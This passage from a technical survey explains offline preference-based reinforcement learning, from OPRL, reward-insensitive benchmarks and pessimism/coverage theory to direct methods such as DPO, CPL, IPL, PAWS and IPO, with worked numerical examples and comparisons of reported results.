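2. A person watches the two recordings and chooses one. The reward models train on the answer with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the program returns to the first step until it has enough answers.
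3. The reward model assigns a reward to every step in the log, including all the steps that nobody watched.
4. An ordinary offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled log.

The 2023 journal version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tests this on the task of rolling a ball to a target in a maze. The dataset contains a million steps of the ball moving between random locations. On a small maze, 5 random comparisons and 10 chosen ones produced a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward for every step. On a larger maze, 15 comparisons were not enough to match a policy trained on the true reward. The labels were synthetic and error-free, and each result is an average of only three runs.

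OPRL can also teach behaviour that is absent from the log. In an open maze, one of the researchers preferred clips in which the ball moved anticlockwise. No recording contained a full lap, but some showed the ball moving right along the bottom and others up the right-hand side. Because the reward model scores each step separately, the offline algorithm could join these pieces into endless laps. Other policies trained on the same log traced a "Z" or the digit 2.

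In another test, the log came from 1,000 random attempts at controlling a cart with a pole hinged to it. The trained policy kept the pole upright and the cart in view for an average of 111 out of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the log. When the researchers asked for anticlockwise spinning instead, the average rose from 72 steps to 190. Random behaviour can therefore be useful training data if it contains enough short stretches of what the person wants.

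### When any reward will do

Before testing OPRL, the researchers checked whether the standard benchmarks needed a reward at all. In 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection for offline reinforcement learning, they replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the scores with AWR. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
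|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the HalfCheetah data, an agent with no information about the task did almost as well as one with the true reward. On the Hopper data, an agent trained with the constant reward did slightly better than one trained with the true reward. The researchers measured how much performance was lost without the true reward, as a share of the gap between the true-reward policy and the worst alternative. The loss was 2.5% for this HalfCheetah dataset and 87% for the small maze. Only 5 of the 17 datasets reached their threshold of 20%, and one of those barely reached it.

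AWR's formula explains much of this. If all rewards are zero, every return and average is zero, so each recorded action gets a weight of 1 and the policy copies the log. If the robot in the log runs fairly well, so does the policy. In the maze log, the ball heads for random places, so a policy that copies those movements doesn't head for the target.

Constant rewards can also reveal information about the task through episode length, a hint that Christiano and colleagues removed from their robot tasks in 2017. With a positive constant, longer Hopper episodes have higher returns, so AWR gives their actions more weight.

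Copying is only part of the explanation, because algorithms that do more than copy show the same effect. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) found that offline agents could learn good and safe behaviour even from the negative of the true reward. The paper attributed this to pessimism, which here means assigning low values to anything the data doesn't cover. Suppose every recording shows a robot running, and the negated reward is −1 for each step of running. Standing still would earn 0, but no recording shows it, so a pessimistic algorithm might value it at −10 per step. The best policy under these values is to keep running.

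Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It produces good behaviour only if the data is narrow enough that staying within it means doing the task well. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, every reward function in a given set leads to a nearly optimal policy, even if the true reward is not in the set.

A dataset may also be enough to distinguish good rewards from bad ones with one algorithm but not with another. On HalfCheetah data from a policy's whole training history, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with the reward set to zero. CQL scored 5,603 with the true reward and −512 with the reward set to zero.

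These findings make a policy's high score weaker evidence that the method learned the right reward. On the medium HalfCheetah data, OPRL scored 103 and training on a constant reward scored 97, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. A convincing test has to include runs of the same algorithm on the same data with zero, random or negated rewards. Many later researchers have instead moved to datasets where the reward matters more.

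### Finding the steps that mattered

Even on a suitable dataset, the reward model must learn which steps in a clip made a person prefer it. The usual model computes the reward for a step from only the current state and action, so it fits poorly when the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. For example, if a robot has to rinse a cup before putting it on the shelf, the final movement looks the same whether or not the robot rinsed the cup.

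*Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to take the history into account. For each step $t$ it outputs a reward $\hat r_t$ that can depend on earlier steps, and an importance weight $w_t$. The score of a clip is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. The part of the network that calculates rewards sees only the past, while the part that calculates weights sees the whole clip. A step early in the clip can therefore get a high weight because of what it led to.

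The experiments used real human preferences and covered navigation, walking robots and robot arms. Some of that data came from D4RL, so good results for the walking robots are weak evidence that the learned rewards were right. Like any other reward model, the network learns from only one answer per pair of clips, and a more flexible network can fit that answer in more ways, including wrong ones.

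Another approach gets more information from the answers. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced LiRE, which places clips in a ranked list. People answer ordinary comparisons and can declare a tie. To add a new clip, they can compare it with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Three comparisons are enough to place a clip among seven others, and its position then implies an answer for all seven pairs.

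The list also indicates how strong preferences are. If people rank four clips A, B, C, D, the gap between A and D must be larger than the gap between B and C. Separate comparisons of A with D and B with C would not reveal this. LiRE's reward models did better than those trained on ordinary pairs, even with fewer answers. The researchers also built an offline dataset designed so that the quality of the learned reward would affect the results. However, one wrong answer can misplace a clip relative to many others in a list.

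Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the rewards that an ordinary network had learned for a robot arm closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat within each clip, although the true reward rose and fell sharply. Their explanation is that training stops pushing two clips apart once the better one has the higher total, although strictly the push only becomes very weak. A lead of 5 points already makes the prediction 99% certain, and a 50-step clip can get that lead from an extra 0.1 on every step, so the network can achieve a low loss without finding the few steps that mattered.

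Gao and colleagues used a single demonstration to find them. For each step in a clip, the program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The weight of the step is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau=0.7$, which worked best, distances of 0.2, 1 and 3 give weights of 75%, 24% and 1%. The score of a clip is again the weighted sum of its rewards, but here the demonstration fixes the weights and training adjusts only the rewards. An answer then mainly changes the rewards of steps that resemble the demonstration.

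They tested this on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects, using recordings from the LiRE researchers. The table gives the average success rate across the tasks, in percent, with 100 or 200 synthetic labels. All methods used the same offline algorithm.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reward network | 45 | 42 |
| OPRL | 46 | 50 |
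| Preference Transformer | 34 | 39 |
| LiRE | 54 | 56 |
| Weights from a demonstration | 62 | 69 |

The ordinary network did slightly worse with twice as many labels, which shows how noisy these results are. On individual tasks, the spread between runs often exceeded 10 points. Preference Transformer came last, probably because its larger network needs more than 200 labels.

The comparison is also uneven, because only Gao's method had a demonstration. A fairer baseline used the same demonstration to generate extra comparisons in which the expert was always preferred. It averaged 47% and then 45%, so most of the gain seems to come from how Gao's method used the demonstration. The method would probably work less well where people can do a task in several very different ways, because it gives little weight to good steps that don't resemble the demonstration.

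### Why an accurate reward can still give a bad policy

All these methods try to make the reward model more accurate. Zhu and colleagues proved that accuracy on the recorded comparisons does not guarantee a good policy, even when the task involves only one decision.

Suppose a delivery robot can turn left or right at a junction, and people compare each turn with the same standard clip, which has a reward of 0. The left turn won 730 of 1,000 comparisons, and the right turn won 3 of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated rewards are 0.99 for left and 1.10 for right. A policy that picks the turn with the higher estimated reward goes right, even though that estimate is based on only four comparisons. The reward model is still very accurate on average over the data, because 99.6% of the comparisons involve the left turn.

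Pessimism corrects this by using the lowest reward that plausibly fits the answers. The rough 95% range is 0.86 to 1.13 for the left turn and −1.2 to 3.4 for the right turn, so the pessimistic policy turns left. Zhu and colleagues proved that policies based on the plain estimate can fail, while pessimistic policies improve at close to the best possible rate as data accumulates, provided the data covers good behaviour. Pessimism matters more when there are many options, because it is more likely that a bad one will look good by chance. Suppose 20 rarely compared turns all have a true reward of −1. The chance that at least one of them wins three or more of its four comparisons is about 72%.

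*Coverage* measures how well the data represents a policy. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $d^\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability in the log. The coverage ratio is

$$C(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}$$

At the junction, the robot turned left in 1,000 of 1,004 recordings. A policy that always turns left has a ratio of 1.004, and a policy that always turns right has a ratio of 251. The data needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to this ratio, so the same guarantee takes 250 times as much data for the policy that always turns right. If no recording shows a right turn, that policy's ratio is infinite and no guarantee is possible. A pessimistic method can therefore find the best behaviour that the log covers well, but not better behaviour that the log lacks.

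In 2023, Wenhao Zhan and colleagues extended this to comparisons of whole trajectories. Their algorithm keeps all the reward functions that fit the answers nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. It measures each policy's return relative to that of a reference policy, because comparisons don't determine the additive constant in the reward. The guarantee applies to any policy the data covers, but in the worst case their measure of coverage is the ratio for whole trajectories. If a route has 20 junctions and the log turns each way half the time, the ratio is 2 at each junction but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the whole route.

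Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that the ratio at each step can be enough if a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. They first studied logs in which each trajectory has one noisy score. For trajectories of $H$ steps, their pessimistic algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and they proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower power of $H$. When every step has its own reward, the known minimum is about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Learning from one score per trajectory therefore requires about $H$ times as many trajectories, or about 50 times as many for a 50-step task.

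The same algorithm works with comparisons in place of scores, and the main part of the bound stays the same, but Ren and Xie proved the matching lower bound only for scores. The bound for comparisons also contains constants that depend on how people choose. These constants may be large when one trajectory is much better than the other, because the answer is almost certain and reveals little about the size of the difference.

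The result is very different if a trajectory counts as good only when every step succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps has two options and only one combination works. If the recorded actions were chosen at random, about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the feedback doesn't distinguish between the failures. Ren and Xie proved that any offline method may then need at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to do reasonably well on a task with $H$ steps, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps. This is a reason to let people compare short clips or reward partial progress instead of asking only whether the whole task succeeded.

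### Asking only about behaviour worth copying

OPRL selects queries where its reward models' predictions differ most, but these may have nothing to do with good behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions. Two of them end the task immediately, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. The other two have a known reward of 0 and lead to states with a high return. The predictions differ most for the first two actions, so OPRL selects queries about those, even though no good policy would choose either.

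OPRIDE compares estimated returns instead of rewards. The program trains two reward functions on different samples of the answers, then runs offline reinforcement learning with each to get two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It asks about the pair of clips that maximises

$$\big|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1))-(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

Suppose the first value function gives two clips scores of 10 and 3, and the second gives them 4 and 8. The formula gives $|6-(-5)|=11$. The functions rank the clips differently, so the answer will be evidence against one of them. If the scores are 10 and 9 under the first function and 4 and 3 under the second, the formula gives 0. The functions still score each clip differently, but the gap between the clips is 1 under both, so a comparison would not help to decide between the functions.

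When training the final policy, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps on which the value estimates vary most. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for 3% of its value instead of 90%. If rewards are positive, this is a form of pessimism, because it keeps the agent from relying on large but uncertain future rewards.

Yang's team tested OPRIDE on 24 Meta-World tasks, using only 10 synthetic comparisons per task. Most of the recorded behaviour was poor. Of the 1,000 trajectories for each task, 50 came from a competent program with some noise added, and in the rest, most actions were random. On the ten tasks the team highlighted, OPRIDE averaged 67. The next best method, an older one that chooses questions by information gain, averaged 57, and OPRL averaged 30. Across all 24 tasks, OPRIDE came first on 18 and tied for first on one.

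The choice of questions made a large difference on some tasks. On a task where the arm sweeps an object to a target, OPRIDE scored 79 with its own questions, 29 with random questions, and 18 with questions chosen by reward disagreement. On a hammering task, its score rose from 50 with 10 comparisons to 79 with 30, and further comparisons added almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues also ran the controls needed to check for the survival instinct on seven tasks. On sweeping, training with zero reward scored 29 and OPRIDE scored 79, so the learned reward clearly mattered. On pushing an object, zero reward scored 58 and OPRIDE 59. OPRL scored only 11 on that task and Preference Transformer 17, so training with a reward learned from ten comparisons can give much worse results than training with zero reward.

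However, with zero reward the offline algorithm should copy the log, so it is hard to explain why the paper lists copying separately with a score of only 1 on the pushing task. This makes the controls less reliable than they look.

### Learning how the world works before learning the task

Most of a logged dataset has no preference labels, and the methods above use this unlabeled part only after they have learned a reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses it beforehand to learn where actions lead.

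For every state and action, the program estimates how much time the agent will spend in each state afterward, with later time counting for less. To get the Q-value of an action, it multiplies the expected time in each state by that state's reward and adds up the results. If driving forward leads to 5 expected steps at the loading dock and 2 in the corridor, after discounting, and the rewards are 1 and −1, the Q-value is $5-2=3$. The expected times stay the same when a new task changes the rewards, as long as the policy is the same.

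A full table of expected times would be far too large, so two neural networks compress it. One network, $B$, summarises each state as a list of a few hundred numbers. Another list of the same length, $z$, describes the task, and the reward of a state is roughly $z\cdot B(s)$. The second network, $F$, gives the Q-value of any action for any task as $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Both networks and the policy are trained on the log before the task is specified.

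Learning a task from comparisons then means finding $z$. The score of a clip in the Bradley–Terry model is $z\cdot b$, where $b$ is the average of $B$ over the clip. This score is a weighted sum of features, as in the early driving experiments, except that the program learned the features itself. Finding $z$ is an easy optimisation problem with no false optima. The program then adjusts the networks and $z$ together to fit the task better.

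The researchers used recordings of simulated robots that had explored without any task. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons per task, the method averaged 847 out of about 1,000 on four tasks for a four-legged robot and 763 on four tasks for a two-legged walker. The best competing method, OPRL, averaged 631 and 254. In a related test on the four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%.

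Much of the gain seems to come from the networks' early training. A version that learned an ordinary reward model from the comparisons and used it to tune the same networks averaged 714 on the four-legged robot, lower than 847 but better than OPRL.

The method also failed as the theory of coverage predicts. In a task where a simulated point had to reach one of the four corners of a square, the method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which the exploring agent had rarely visited. OPRL also did badly there, scoring 53. More comparisons would probably not help with that corner, because the log contains too few visits to it for a policy to learn how to get there.

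### How far people took part

All the results above come from synthetic labels, except those from the Preference Transformer experiments and the orbiting ball. The tests with people are small, and the same methods don't always perform best.

For OPRL, six people each answered 100 random questions about the larger maze, and the program then selected 15 answers to train on. When everyone's answers were pooled, selection by disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 45 for a random policy. When each person's answers were kept separate, random selection did slightly better on average. All six people also taught the ball to orbit the open maze. People could use the method, but the test gave no evidence that selection by disagreement helped. The researchers argue that a pool of 100 to 600 questions is too small for selection to matter.

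Gao and colleagues collected 200 human labels for each of two Meta-World tasks. Their method succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. Their method did somewhat better with the human labels than with the same number of synthetic ones, but the test with human labels was probably easier, because experienced annotators compared clips from policies of different skill levels, which usually makes the better clip obvious.

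Yang and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, with 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best method. However, OPRIDE had chosen the comparisons, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

The method that first learns from unlabelled data lost most of its lead when people provided the labels. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, it succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 70% for LiRE. On two tasks where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for a method without a reward model and only 5 and 14 for LiRE. To build its lists, LiRE needs clips that appear in several comparisons, and the pen dataset rarely repeats a clip. The researchers left OPRL out of this test because that method has to choose its own questions.

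Although offline learning was meant to avoid trial runs on real robots, all of these tests with people took place in simulators or games. Simulators also helped the researchers tune their methods. On a task where the arm closes a tap, OPRIDE scored 73 with its reduced discount factor set to 0.7, but between 55 and 61 with every other value they tried. They found the best value by running the trained policies and reading the true score. Someone with only a log and a few comparisons would have to let the robot act to do the same.

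## Learning a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model

An offline method with a reward model may train three or four neural networks: the reward model, one or two networks that estimate values, and the policy. Each network after the first learns from the output of the one before it. If the reward model slightly overrates a movement, the error accumulates in the value estimates over many steps, and the policy then favours the states where the total error is largest. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) attributes the large differences between runs of the same method to this accumulation of errors.

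A reward model also needs tuning. In Hejna and Sadigh's tests, training the reward model too little or too much made the final policy worse, and finding the right stopping point usually takes extra comparisons held out from training. Reinforcement learning adds more settings to tune. Several groups therefore looked for ways to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The mathematics is simplest for language models.

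### From robots to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They treated a prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as a single action. The response took the place of the segment, and the reward model gave it one score instead of one for every step. People saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best.

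About 5,000 labels were enough to change the style of the text. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. Summarising took 60,000 labels, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy.

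A language model trained only to maximise the learned reward would drift towards any text that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

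If training makes a response ten times as likely, the penalty for producing it is $\beta\ln 10\approx2.3\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, and it preserves variety. In the style tasks, people had judged only the style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent.

OpenAI used the same objective for InstructGPT in 2022 and had labellers rank responses to a wide range of requests. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

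### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

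Putting this expression for $r$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives them 18%, 29% and 53%. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives the third response more than 99.9%.

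For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to list. Ziegler and colleagues instead approximated $\pi^*$ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more likely.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that learning from comparisons does not require $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let $\rho_w$ be its probability for the preferred response divided by the reference policy's. If $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the other response, the usual loss becomes

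$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)$$

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy $\pi_\theta$ by ordinary supervised learning, with no sampling during training. The policy also serves as a reward model, because $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the reward for which $\pi_\theta$ would be the best policy.

In a small example, a prompt has three responses, and the policy starts out equal to the reference:

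- A has a probability of 20%.
- B has a probability of 30%.
- C has a probability of 50%.

Suppose a person prefers A to B. With $\beta=1$, both implicit rewards start at 0, so the predicted preference for A is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the policy stores a separate logit for each response, a gradient step raises A's logit and lowers B's by $(1-0.5)$ times the step size. After a step of size 1, the probabilities of A, B and the third response are 32.6%, 18.0% and 49.4%. The implicit rewards of A and B are now 0.49 and −0.51, the predicted preference is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. The next step on the same comparison is about half as large, because the error (1 minus the predicted preference) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.269.

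Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the comparisons nor the best policy, so the change of variables loses no generality. DPO still assumes that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. On language models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled sentiment better than PPO with a reward model, and did as well or better at summarising and at answering single questions.

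### Contrastive preference learning

The DPO loss does not apply directly to robots, because a robot takes many actions in a row and two clips rarely start in the same state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem with the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people compare clips by the optimal advantages of their actions.

They used a version of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices varied. If the advantages take this bonus into account, the optimal policy is

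$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives each clip the score $\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy so that preferred clips score higher. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would take all the actions in the clip. If that probability is 0.2 for one clip and 0.1 for the other, the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is $0.2/(0.2+0.1)\approx 67\%$. DPO is the special case in which clips are one step long and start in the same state.

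With unlimited comparisons, CPL finds the optimal policy. It also avoids the unknown constant in learned rewards, because adding a nonzero constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that mostly choose actions absent from the data. If the two probabilities in the example were 0.002 and 0.001, the prediction would still be 67%. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiplied the losing clip's score by a number $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give a prediction of 39%, and doubling both raises it to 47%. Staying close to recorded behaviour therefore lowers the policy's loss.

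They compared CPL on six Meta-World tasks with a two-stage method that learned a score for each step and then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates values using only recorded actions. CPL did better on five tasks when the input was the simulator's state and each clip appeared in one comparison. When the input was camera images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

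The labels were synthetic and followed the regret model, as CPL assumes. With human labels, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 to the two-stage method's 89 on one Hopper dataset, but 48 to its 72 on one dataset for a two-legged walker. CPL also needed more labels than the 100 or 500 human answers available, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and used it to label many more pairs.

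### Recovering the reward from a value function

Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, keeps the value function and drops the reward model. A Q-value is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the second part recovers the reward:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the next state has a value of 4 and $\gamma=0.9$, the implied reward is $5-0.9\times4=1.4$. IPL sums these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the Q-values to fit people's answers. It alternates this with a standard step that updates $V$ towards a better policy. Like the 2017 method, IPL assumes that people compare partial returns.

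The comparisons don't determine a constant in the implied rewards, so the Q-values can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalized the square of the implied rewards. Without this penalty, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10.

IPL's reported results matched those of an ordinary reward model with IQL on six of eight datasets with human labels, counting small losses as ties. The reward model averaged 84 across all eight datasets and IPL averaged 79, although IPL's results varied less between runs.

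An earlier implementation of the two-stage method, with an ordinary reward model, had averaged 68 on the same datasets. Hejna and Sadigh raised the average to 84 by tuning the reward model's training more carefully and adding cropped clips. Surprisingly, this gain is larger than most that researchers report from dropping the reward model.

### Staying close to the preferred clip

An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, made a simpler assumption: a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than like the other one. Their method, DPPO, measures the average distance $d$ between the actions in a clip and the actions the policy would take in the same states. It then trains the policy to increase

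$$\log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred clip. The factor $\lambda$, again below 1, keeps the policy from moving away from both clips at once.

DPPO also trains a network to predict people's choices between whole clips, so that it can use the unlabelled part of the dataset. An and colleagues found that this network could reverse its prediction when a clip shifted by a few frames, so they penalised it for predicting a preference between two almost identical clips. The network assigns no reward to single steps, so there is no need to work out which step mattered, but any mistakes in its predictions still affect the policy.

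On six walking and running datasets with human labels, DPPO averaged 79, compared with 68 for Preference Transformer, a two-stage method. On two datasets for a robot hand turning a pen, DPPO scored 76, while IQL scored 53 even with the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that value estimates work poorly when a robot has as many as 24 joints to control.

DPPO's lead on the walking tasks may come partly from a weak baseline. Hejna and Sadigh also used four of those datasets, and their tuned reward model averaged 88 on them, compared with 85 for DPPO. The two groups ran separate experiments, so the 3-point difference means little, but DPPO has no clear advantage on these four datasets.

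### Keeping a learned score and changing the next step

Two methods from 2026 keep a learned score but change how the second stage uses it. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, start from the fact that comparisons test a reward model only on the difference between two clips' total rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning still treats the model's output for each step as correct.

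Their method, PVO, first fits a reward model in the usual way. It then calculates the rewards implied by the value function, as IPL does, and trains the value function so that the difference between two clips' total rewards matches the difference under the reward model. If the reward model gives two clips totals of 6 and 2, and the value function implies 5 and 3, the differences are 4 and 2, so the loss is $(2-4)^2=4$. An error on one step matters less if another step in the clip offsets it.

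Kang and Oh proved that the amount of data PVO needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. No method can improve on that rate. But the proof requires the data to cover every policy that the value functions could produce, whereas pessimistic methods only need it to cover a good one.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, keep the learned score and drop the value estimates. Their network learns an advantage for each step from the comparisons, with the regret model. The policy then copies the recorded clips, giving each clip $\tau$ a single weight:

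$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{\tau}e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

This is advantage-weighted regression with one weight per clip instead of one per action. $A(\tau)$ is the sum of the clip's advantages, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the policy favor clips with higher totals more strongly. If two clips have totals of 2 and −2, the first gets 55 times the weight of the second with $\lambda=1$, but only 2.7 times with $\lambda=4$. PAWS chooses $\lambda$ automatically so that a set share of the clips, usually 10%, effectively contributes.

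With 500 labels on ten Meta-World tasks, PAWS, which weights whole clips, succeeded in 78% of attempts. The same kind of network succeeded in only 67% when each step had its own weight. This supports the view that learned scores are reliable for whole clips but not for single steps. However, each clip in these datasets came from one policy, so quality varied little within a clip. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a clip mixes good and bad actions.

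### How the methods compare

Both 2026 papers compare their method with several of the others. The table shows average success rates in percent, with synthetic labels. The papers use different tasks and datasets, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Fits a score for each step first? | Taranovic and colleagues, 50 labels | Taranovic and colleagues, 500 labels | Kang and Oh, 500 or 1,000 labels |
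|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copying all clips | No | 46 | 57 | – |
| CPL | No | 43 | 68 | – |
| IPL | No | 46 | 60 | 27 |
| DPPO | No | – | – | 15 |
| IQL on learned scores | Yes | 49 | 71 | 56 |
| Preference Transformer | Yes | 50 | 74 | 40 |
| PVO | Yes | – | – | 68 |
| PAWS | Yes | 51 | 78 | – |

In both sets of tests, every method that fits a score first did better on average than every method that does not. With 50 labels, CPL and IPL did no better than copying all the clips, including the bad ones. These results reverse CPL's original lead over the two-stage method.

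The comparison has weaknesses. In each paper, the best method is the authors' own, and Kang and Oh took the results for IPL, DPPO and Preference Transformer from earlier work. DPPO also depends on a large unlabelled dataset. Taranovic and colleagues had no such dataset, and they left DPPO out of their main tests after it succeeded in 9% of attempts on one task and 1% on another.

In the only one of these experiments that used human labels, ten people each labelled 50 pairs for two tasks. PAWS opened a door in 82% to 86% of attempts, depending on the network, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 56% for CPL. On pressing a button, the results for PAWS and Preference Transformer were too close to show which was better.

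Leaving out the reward model also saves little computing time. Kang and Oh report that fitting a reward model to 1,000 comparisons took less than a minute, while learning values and a policy took more than two hours. CPL saves time because it doesn't estimate values. PAWS also avoids estimating them, but it keeps a learned score.

### When everyone agrees

Doubts about DPO for language models, where it became popular, concern long training runs. Most datasets contain only one preference judgment per pair, so the loss is computed as if the preferred response would always win. DPO can then keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

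Azar and colleagues examined this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). Let $h$ be the expression inside DPO's $\sigma$ divided by $\beta$, which is the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, DPO's loss is lowest at $h=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this gap is 22 when 90% prefer the first response, 46 when 99% do, and infinite when everyone does. An infinite gap means the second response has zero probability, however high $\beta$ is set to strengthen the KL penalty.

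Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

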